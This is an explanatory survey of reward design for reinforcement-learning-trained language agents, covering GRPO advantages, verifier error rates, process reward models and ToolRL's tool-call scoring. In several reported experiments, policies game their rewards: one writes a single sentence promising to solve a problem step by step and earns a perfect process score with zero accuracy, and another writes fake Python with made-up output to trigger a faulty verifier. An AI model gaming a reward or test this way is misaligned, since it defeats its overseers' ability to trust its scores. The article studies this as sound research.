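# Reward design for language agents trained by reinforcement learning: single-turn, tool-use and multi-turn environments compared

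## How a reward trains a language agent, and what separates the three settings

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result and making the actions behind good scores more likely. A language agent is a large language model that acts through text. It might answer a question, write a query for a search engine, or issue commands to a computer and read the output. Reward design is the choice of what to score and when to deliver the score. The score is the only feedback the training procedure uses, so any goal the designer leaves out of it has no direct influence on the model.

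*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which actions caused a result, divides the field's history into three overlapping phases. Around 2022, developers began training chat models on scores from a second model trained to predict human preferences. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 came next, and developers trained them by checking their final answers to mathematics problems. Since 2024, researchers have trained agents to browse websites, repair software or operate a desktop, where one attempt can run to a hundred exchanges before producing a result to score.

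A common rule of thumb is to score the final answer when the task takes a single response, add a score for the tool calls when the model uses tools, and score intermediate steps when the task is long. Judging this rule requires some understanding of how a score changes a model's weights.

### One update, from prompt to weights

The model being trained is called the *policy* because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. For each prompt, such as a word problem, the training program samples several attempts from the policy, eight for instance, with enough randomness that they differ. A *verifier*, a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs a set of tests, scores each attempt 1 or 0. The training program converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than a baseline. It then adjusts the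 model's weights so that the tokens (word fragments) in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the average score of the group. For a reward of 0 or 1, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the advantage of attempt i, with score Rᵢ, as

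Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the two successes together have the same total weight as the six failures.

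Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the gradient that *DeepSeekMath* derives, the advantage multiplies the direction of weight change that would make each token more likely, and the program averages the results over the attempt's tokens and then over the group. If a successful attempt is 1,000 tokens long, the update raises the probability of all 1,000, including those in a false start that the model later corrected. In a failed attempt, it lowers the probability of sound steps along with that of the mistake that caused the failure. These errors partly cancel over many prompts, since sound steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but this takes data.

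Two mechanisms keep the update small. The first compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that produced the attempts. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model training started from.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes the narrow band, usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score from each point in the text. This prediction serves as the baseline, so PPO can give different tokens in one attempt different advantages. Those advantages are only as accurate as the critic's predictions, and Zhang says accurate critics are notoriously difficult to train on sequences of thousands of tokens.

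Zhang gives the GRPO formula without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves, which the textbook lists as a bias of the method. With one success in eight attempts, the success has an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. With four successes in eight, each has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it.

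### Groups with identical scores

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The reward then contributes nothing to the update, leaving only the penalty that pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

The probability that all eight scores agree depends on the policy's success rate p on the prompt. For independent attempts and a reward of 0 or 1, it is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 0.01 at p = 0.5, 0.10 at p = 0.25, 0.43 at p = 0.1 and about 0.85 at p = 0.02, so on a task that hard the policy usually learns nothing from its eight attempts. Because p is specific to each prompt, a training set with an average success rate of one half could consist entirely of prompts the policy always solves and prompts it never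 solves, in which case every group would be useless.

*Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies two main obstacles to training tool-using agents: these wasted groups, and how little a 0-or-1 score reveals about intermediate steps. The usual response to wasted groups is to discard them. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects attempts with a nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer, drops any group whose mean success lies outside the range 0.05 to 0.95. With eight attempts per group, that removes exactly the groups in which all succeed or all fail. The filter probably uses success rather than the full score because the score also contains small tie-breaking terms, with weights of 0.05 and 0.2 against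 an outcome of plus or minus one. Attempts with the same outcome can therefore still differ slightly in score, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation would enlarge those differences to the size of a real success.

Discarding a group of attempts does not recover the compute used to run them. *Screenshots or Tools?* runs eight attempts on each of 74 tasks for every update, which makes 592 attempts of up to 50 steps. Larger groups are less likely to fail entirely. With a success rate of p = 0.02, 64 attempts all fail only about 27 per cent of the time, but they take eight times as much compute as a group of eight.

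Long tasks tend to have a low p. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (2026) gives the simplest argument for this. If a workflow has T steps and the policy gets each one right with probability q, it completes the whole workflow with probability q to the power T. A policy that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 37-step workflow only 2 per cent of the time. Most real agents do better than this because they can notice an error message and try again, but the calculation explains why designers of long tasks look for something to score besides final success.

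### What the environment does between prompt and score

The environment is everything outside the model that responds to it. In a *single-turn* task, the model may reason at length, but it receives nothing from the environment between the prompt and the verifier's score of its one response. In a *tool-use* task, the environment returns results the model asked for, such as search snippets, program output or an error message, and the model uses them in its answer. In a *multi-turn* task, the environment changes state or replies as a user, over many turns that depend on one another. For example, a file stays edited, a shopping basket fills up, or a customer reveals a further condition. *MUA-RL* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between text-only attempts, attempts with tool execution, and attempts with both tools and a user.

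Tool use and multi-turn work differ in degree. A single call that books a flight changes the state of the world, and a research question may need twenty searches, each prompted by the last.

Two formal descriptions underlie the three settings. The first treats text generation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice, at the level of tokens. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and each action adds the next token to it. The reward comes at the end. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats the entire response as one action, so the process ends after a single step.

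The second description works at the level of turns and treats the model's whole response as the action. From here on, a *turn* means one complete model response together with the environment's reply, and a *trajectory* means the full record of an attempt. What happens next depends on the environment, and the agent sees only part of the environment's state, so the process is partially observable. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads the task and the current page and writes a command, such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button. The shop returns the next page, a reward and a signal indicating whether the attempt is over. The reward function in Zhang and colleagues also fits this description, giving one amount for completing the task, another for progress at a given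 step, and zero otherwise.

Partial observability makes a bad score harder to interpret, because a final score of 0 can have different causes. Zhang distinguishes three: the agent had the information and chose badly, it lacked the information and could not have obtained it, or it was right to look for information but found none.

Whichever description the designer adopts, the policy still produces tokens one at a time, so a turn-level reward must be assigned to a particular token. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) assigns each turn's reward to the last token of the model's response, because the environment executes a command only once it is complete. It also excludes the environment's text, such as web pages and error messages, from the update. The policy did not write this text, and without the masking, training would adjust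 the probability of producing it.

Zhang gives typical sizes for trajectories on well-known benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH | competition problems | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME and similar | hard competition problems | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| ALFWorld, WebShop | household tasks in text, online shopping | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
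| WebArena | tasks on realistic websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench | repairs to real software projects | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld | tasks on a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

The settings differ in how many times the environment intervenes rather than in token length, since a hard competition problem takes as many tokens as a shopping trip in WebShop, and often more. The longest tasks have both many turns and many tokens. One SWE-bench set-up that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, all of which would share a single advantage under plain GRPO. How much this weakens the training signal is less settled than the table might suggest. Zhang at one point puts the loss of signal per action at roughly a hundredfold for 100 turns, but later denies that any universal multiplier follows from length alone. The later statement is safer because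 the loss also depends on the baseline and on how the actions in a trajectory relate to each other.

Papers define "multi-turn" differently, so readers need to check the definition before comparing them. Wang and Ammanabrolu complain that some papers apply the term to a single question answered with tools, which makes results hard to compare. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), for example, the agent makes a tool call and then answers the question, which is tool use by the definition above. In *CM2* (2026), a turn begins when the user writes a message, and the agent's actions and the tools' responses within that turn are called "steps". *RODS* (2026) also counts user instructions as turns, so one turn may contain a series of tool calls. A "turn-level reward" can therefore be a score for one tool call in one paper and for an entire exchange with a user in another.

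### The usual pairing

The online primer *agentic RL* states the rule of thumb as a table, which runs as follows once economy joins reliability as a goal of tool use:

| Setting | Reward type | Typical signal | Optimisation goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | outcome reward: one score for the final result | correctness of the answer | accuracy |
| Tool use | hybrid: checks on calls plus an outcome reward | tool-call success and the final result | reliable and economical tool use |
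| Multi-turn | step-wise reward, plus a delayed outcome reward | completion of subgoals | finishing long tasks |

A single response offers only one thing to score, but a tool call offers more because a program can check whether the call is well formed and whether it runs. A designer may also want to discourage waste. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that multiplies correctness by efficiency, so that a right answer reached through redundant calls receives a lower reward. On long tasks, according to the primer, a score that arrives only after many steps doesn't show which of them mattered, and rewards for subgoals supply that missing information.

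This rule still needs testing, and current practice already departs from it. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) trains agents on long interactive tasks with one outcome reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn. *RODS* gives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of a whole series of user instructions, and *MUA-RL* does the same for agents that talk to a simulated user. *MUA-RL* argues that a plain success score leaves the agent free to reach the goal by any route, while rewards for format or call syntax invite *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the score without doing the job. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), however, surveys several search and tool-use systems that add rewards at the end of each round to a final one. The multi-turn row of the table therefore describes one approach to reward design among several.

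### Grading and timing

The pairing also merges two choices that a designer can make separately: how finely to grade a result and when to give the reward.

*R3L* (2026) shows in three standard environments that what a reward measures can vary separately from when it arrives. ALFWorld gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. WebShop scores the share of requested product attributes that the purchase matches, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, scores the share of subgoals completed. In that paper's experiments, all three rewards arrive only when the attempt ends. ScienceWorld therefore combines the signal that the table lists for multi-turn tasks, subgoal completion, with the timing it lists for single-turn tasks. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* uses the opposite combination, an all-or-nothing check on an early action, which gives a flat 0.2 if the tool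 call in the first turn executes correctly.

Finer grading alone can produce an update from a group that would otherwise give none. If eight attempts in WebShop all buy the wrong product, a 0-or-1 score gives eight zeros and no update. If four of those attempts match half of the requested attributes and four match a quarter, a graded score has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as in a group with four full successes and four complete failures. This is useful when matching more attributes leads towards a correct purchase, but less so otherwise, because after division by the standard deviation the advantages don't reflect how small the difference was or that every attempt failed.

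Giving a reward earlier does not by itself change the update under plain GRPO, which adds up the rewards of an attempt and gives every token the same advantage. If a valid call is worth 0.2 and a right answer is worth 1, the total is 1.2 whether the program gives the 0.2 at the first turn or at the last. Timing matters when the algorithm treats turns differently. One variant in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits each token only with the normalised rewards of the steps that follow it, so a subgoal reached at turn 3 adds nothing to the tokens of turn 10. PPO with a good critic has a similar effect. A discount factor also makes timing matter by shrinking later rewards. At 0.99 per turn, a reward 50 turns away counts for about 0.61 of its full value.

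Arguments for intermediate rewards often conflate how finely a reward is graded with when it is given. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* objects that a score of 0 cannot distinguish a model that picked the wrong tool at the first step from one that got everything right until a typo in the last call. A graded score at the end would distinguish them, but locating the typo would require a reward tied to that particular call and an advantage computed for it. An experiment that replaces a 0-or-1 final score with subgoal rewards changes both grading and timing, so if the agent improves, the result does not show which change was responsible.

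## Single-turn tasks: rewarding the correct answer

In a single-turn task, the verifier scores a single response. For mathematics, it finds the final answer in the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the known answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning models to write the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule can find it. The verifier may check that the characters match, allow a numerical tolerance, or use symbolic algebra to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. For code, the verifier runs the program on test inputs and checks the outputs.

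DeepSeek added a *format reward*, with the same weight as the accuracy reward, for enclosing the reasoning in a pair of tags, whether or not the reasoning or the answer is right. Early in training, when every attempt in a group may be wrong, a difference in format can be the only source of an update, so the policy may learn the layout first. Once every attempt has the tags, all receive the same format reward, and subtracting the group average cancels it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of efforts to replicate the model, notes that the format reward in one of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reached its maximum within about 60 steps. As of May 2025, the survey had found no rigorous experiment showing that the format reward helps.

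### All tests or a fraction of them

A test suite gives the designer a choice that a single numerical answer does not. The verifier can require a program to pass every test, or it can pay for the fraction passed. Suppose eight attempts at one problem face ten tests. One passes all ten, three pass eight, three pass two and one passes none. The GRPO formula gives these advantages:

| Tests passed | Attempts | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, fraction passed |
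|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | +2.65 | +1.39 |
| 8 | 3 | −0.38 | +0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.38 | −0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.38 | −1.39 |

With the fractional score, the three programs that pass eight tests have a combined advantage of 2.50, against 1.39 for the correct one, so nearly two thirds of the positive advantage goes to incorrect programs. The designer may want this if those programs fail only on an edge case, because they then share most of their text with a correct solution. But if eight of the ten tests expect the output "NO", a program that always prints "NO" also earns 0.8.

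The fractional score is more attractive when no attempt passes every test, because it can still produce an update, as partial credit can in WebShop. Designers of software agents face the same trade-off because the policy often fails software tasks completely.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept an incorrect one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly produce false negatives. At least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average, and only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. Results also depend heavily on configuration. Four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of mathematically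 equivalent rewrites. Code tests more often produce false positives, because a wrong program passes unless some test exposes the error. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, measured success fell by up to 28.9 per cent.

If the errors are random, their effect on training is easy to calculate. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. A correct response then scores 1 − b on average and an incorrect one scores a, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

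J = 1 − a − b

Subtracting the group's average reward removes the reward that correct and incorrect responses have in common, so the learning signal scales with J, which is 1 minus the sum of the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker in the review had 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives, so its J was 0.90. A language model used as the verifier had 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives, so its J was 0.50.

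This calculation predicts that learning will be slower but still in the right direction as long as J is positive, and some experiments are consistent with this. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards of 40 per cent of the training questions, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But another model collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee successful training. The formula also treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful, but *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the source of the analysis based on J, found that high false-positive rates often did more damage than high false-negative rates at the same J.

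Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used deliberately faulty verifiers to train small models to add and subtract decimals. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a clean verifier. When it accepted any answer close to the right one, almost every response earned the full reward by about step 50, and progress stalled.

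Gupta and Joshi also had the verifier accept any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent because the model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by made-up output, instead of doing the arithmetic. Few responses contained the word when training began, so the initial false-positive rate was very low and did not predict the fall in accuracy.

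Natural errors don't always do this much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code tests with real gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the gaps inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems. A designer therefore needs to know both how many wrong responses the verifier accepts and whether the policy can find and repeat them.

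### Why the final answer is often enough

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known model trained with rewards for little more than correct final answers. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of fine-tuning on worked examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, so the verifier scored about 5.3 million responses. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The responses also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek did not directly reward either behaviour.

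Three features of single-turn tasks make it possible to reward only the correct answer. The model writes the whole response itself, so it can correct a mistake before the verifier checks the answer. Checking an answer takes very little compute compared with generating it. And because no website or user has to respond, the designer can draw many samples per question, which averages out much of the error from giving every token the same credit.

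The model must still succeed sometimes to learn from this reward. DeepSeek's researchers report that their early experiments with 7-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured the share of training prompts on which every attempt by a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed. After one pass through the data, that share fell only from 45.6 to 39.9 per cent on the MATH problem set and from 82.9 to 78.2 per cent on a harder set. A separate question is whether training on final answers extends what a model can solve or mostly makes it more reliable at what it could already solve.

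### The case for scoring reasoning steps

A final-answer reward cannot locate a mistake, and it gives full credit to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. A *process reward model* addresses both problems by scoring each step of a solution. The usual historical reference is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, which produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team then trained a model on these labels to predict the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60.

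For each test problem, a separate model wrote many solutions and the process reward model picked the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 recent exam questions, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

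The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so a smaller experiment varied only the type of label. Step labels again produced the better reward model, partly because checking only the final answer had marked some badly reasoned solutions as correct. Outcome labels from a large process reward model, which could catch these solutions, worked better than labels from the answer key.

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning or any other method to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so that model never adapted to the scorer. A policy in training changes its responses over thousands of updates towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including responses it overrates. A scorer can therefore choose well among ordinary solutions and still be a poor reward.

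### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek did find such models useful for ranking finished solutions, which fits Lightman and colleagues' result. The discussion includes no figures, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not show the approach cannot work.

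The labelling problem has eased somewhat. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that scores steps without human labels. A model writes several continuations from a step, and the step's score is the fraction that reach the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for correctly judging whether whole solutions are right, and finds that the model also gets better at checking individual steps.

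Reward hacking remains a serious problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems using only the scores of a process reward model. With one scorer, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With another, which is designed to identify the first wrong step, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no wrong step. The experiment had no comparison run with a final-answer reward, and a model this small might have learned little from such hard problems under any reward. Still, it shows that a policy can earn a nearly perfect score without solving any problems.

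A policy can also exploit how a step is defined. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one scorer led the policy to produce empty or nonsensical responses. After that scorer was retrained on different labels, the policy put its whole solution into one long step.

### Letting the verifier decide when step scores count

Agrawal and colleagues keep the process reward model but restrict when it is used. Their method, VeriGate, updates from the step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, so that the verifier gives no signal. It ignores the step scores when every answer is correct, and applies ordinary GRPO when the group contains both correct and incorrect answers.

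For those groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the solution. It then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation. Take two failed solutions of three steps, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. The sums are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1, and the advantages come to about

- 1.70, 0.26 and −1.01 for the first solution
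- 0.74, −0.69 and −1.01 for the second.

The opening steps have equal scores, but the one that led to a better second step receives more credit.

Step scores are not negative, however, so early steps have larger sums simply because more steps follow them. If every step in both solutions scored 0.5, the first steps would still have an advantage of +1.22 and the last steps −1.22. Longer solutions tend to collect more credit for the same reason.

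The authors trained on mathematics problems and tested on six benchmarks. The averages for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, calculated from their results, are:

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, final answer only | 24.8 |
| DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups with identical scores | 24.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without division by the standard deviation | 26.6 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, no gate | 10.0 |
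| Step scores multiplied into one reward, with the gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Agrawal and colleagues describe VeriGate's improvement over GRPO as about 20 per cent, and about 12 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures average the relative gain on each benchmark, so a small change to a low score counts heavily. At 7 billion parameters, solving three AIME problems out of thirty instead of two counts as a 50 per cent gain. The average score rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model, over two thirds of it from a single benchmark, and by 1.6 points for the larger one, from 42.0 to 43.6. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate at the smaller size and beat it on MATH-500.

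The evidence for the gate itself is much stronger. Adding it to the simplest use of step scores raised the average from 10.0 to 26.7, while VeriGate's more elaborate method of distributing credit added only 1.1 points more. In the 7-billion-parameter run, training with ungated step scores ended only about one point below GRPO. That run trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have made the policy less able to exploit the scorer.

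Other work suggests that ignoring step scores in mixed groups is too strict. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) adds step scores to the usual outcome advantage in every group. For wrong answers, it first subtracts the average step score of all the wrong answers in the group. One fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 where the average was 0.643, so its bonus before weighting was 0.093. Averaged over ten random seeds, the method reached 74.9 per cent on MATH-500, against 69.7 per cent for outcome-only training with twice as many samples per prompt.

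The paper explains the subtraction as a way to reduce noise without changing the expected update. That seems wrong, because the identity it relies on holds for an average over all responses, and the paper applies it only to the wrong ones. A better reason for the subtraction is that a constant bonus for wrong answers pushes the policy towards answering wrongly, and the subtraction removes that push. VeriGate found no consistent benefit from adding a weighted outcome reward to the step scores on every prompt, but it did not centre the scores of wrong answers in this way. The two papers start from different models, so comparing their accuracy figures does not show which method is better.

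A third design also uses correctness to limit the effect of the extra score. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) scores the structure of the reasoning, but that score can only raise the advantage of a correct answer or lower that of a wrong one. The designs all give the verifier priority over the learned or structural score. They differ in which responses still need a score beyond the verifier's, and a direct comparison on the same model would be more informative than the existing results.

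### What a correctness reward leaves out

Even a perfect answer checker does not reward sound reasoning, since a lucky guess earns as much as a proof. *PRIME* (2026) tested a stricter rule that required both a correct answer and reasoning consistent with it, as judged by a large language model. Average accuracy rose from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one, though the judge can itself make mistakes. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a gain of about ten points for step rewards over outcome rewards in a very small model, but the result comes from single training runs and 45 test problems, so the gain amounts to four or five problems.

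A reward for correctness also gives the same score to a correct response of 500 tokens and one of 5,000. If extra checking makes success more likely, training favours the longer response. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. To counter this preference for length, Liu and colleagues reward the share of tokens that lie on a path to the answer. R1-Zero also mixed languages within its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

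A 0-or-1 score gives the model no reason to admit uncertainty. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always at least as good. Stating a confidence level doesn't change the score either. A designer could instead give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. Guessing would then score higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), which is one half when c is 1 and three quarters when c is 3.

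## Tool use: scoring the tool call itself

A tool call is easier to check than most of what a language model writes, because another program must be able to read it. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool by its *schema*, which specifies the tool's name, purpose, arguments and output format.

"Tool-call success" can refer to any of four checks. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles on 25 November.

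| Check | What the checker needs | What it catches | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call parses | a parser | a missing bracket | accepts a tool that doesn't exist |
| It fits the schema | the tool's documentation | a missing date | accepts an expired payment card |
| It executes | a real or simulated tool | the expired card | accepts a booking for 25 December |
| It matches a reference call | a correct call written in advance | the wrong date | rejects a different call that would also have worked |

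A call can pass the first three checks and still be useless. For example, an irrelevant lookup of the weather in Oslo can parse, fit the tool's schema and run without error. A failed execution is also hard to interpret, since the tool may be down, or the error may contain information the agent needed, such as that the flight is full.

Only the reference match reflects what the user wanted, and only as well as the writer of the reference understood it. Another advantage is that no tool has to run during training. *SpaceTools* (2025), which trains models to use tools for spatial reasoning, includes a baseline of this kind. The baseline splits each T-turn record of Claude's tool use into T separate exercises. A call earns 1 if its format, tool name and arguments all match the record, and 0 otherwise.

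### ToolRL's reward for a partly correct call

In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) give partial credit instead. They trained on 4,000 examples from three public datasets, again cutting longer dialogues into single steps. The model reads the dialogue so far and writes the next call or calls, and the reward depends on how closely these match the reference. Each example is therefore a single-turn task by the definition used here, even though the model is learning to use tools.

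The format reward is 1 if the response contains the required fields, such as the reasoning and the tool call, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward adds three scores:

- for tool names, the number that appear in both the response and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either
- for parameter names, the same ratio within each reference call, summed over the calls
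- for values, the number of reference parameters that the policy filled in correctly.

The highest possible total, S, is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of reference parameters. The formula then stretches the result to a range from −3 to 3:

correctness = 6 × (total / S) − 3

Take one reference call with two parameters, so that S = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the policy picks the right tool, names both parameters correctly and gets one value right, its total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The correctness reward is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5, and a correct format brings the reward to 2.5 out of a possible 4. Other responses to the same exercise would score as follows:

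| Response | Total out of 4 | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| everything right | 4 | 3 |
| everything right, plus a call to a second, unneeded tool | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| one value wrong | 3 | 1.5 |
| one parameter misnamed, the other right | 2.33 | 0.5 |
| right tool, both parameters misnamed | 1 | −1.5 |
| no call | 0 | −3 |

The score for tool names compares sets, so a repeated name counts once. As printed, the formula would give full marks to an agent that booked the same flight twice.

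Stretching the tool-call score to the range from −3 to 3 affects only its weight relative to the format reward. A perfect call earns 6 points more than no call, while a correct layout earns 1. Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, multiplying the scores by 6 and subtracting 3 leaves the advantages unchanged when every response in the group has the right layout.

Qian and colleagues tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool calls. Reinforcement learning raised the overall accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 41.97 to 58.38 per cent. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, lowered it to 36.53 per cent when given the same 4,000 exercises. On the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, this model reached only 18.12 per cent and the three smaller ones stayed under 4 per cent. The models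 had practised single calls, each starting from a correct history, and had not learned to complete a whole series.

### What happened when the reward changed

The paper varies the reward in three ways on the smaller models. BFCL accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ToolRL as described** | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| *Type:* bonus for longer reasoning | 33.23 | 48.89 | 44.98 |
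| *Type:* the same, with a target length that grows | 28.51 | 48.24 | 43.15 |
| *Scale:* correctness cut to the range −1 to 1 | 39.47 | 51.76 | 42.47 |
| *Scale:* sudden shift from format to correctness | 38.85 | 50.66 | 41.33 |
| *Scale:* gradual shift from format to correctness | 45.71 | 53.81 | 46.85 |
| *Granularity:* tool names and parameter names must match exactly | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
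| *Granularity:* a call's parameters and values must all match | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| *Granularity:* everything in the step must match | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

The length bonus made the models reason for longer, but the smallest one scored 13 points lower with it. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew longer as it got better at mathematics, whereas choosing a tool and filling in its arguments may need little extra reasoning.

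The sudden shift in scale after 30 training steps did worse than fixed weights on all three models. The gradual shift did better on two of them. In the printed formula for the gradual shift, format and correctness start with equal ranges and end at a ratio of 1 to 3, so even at the end format counts for more than in the original reward.

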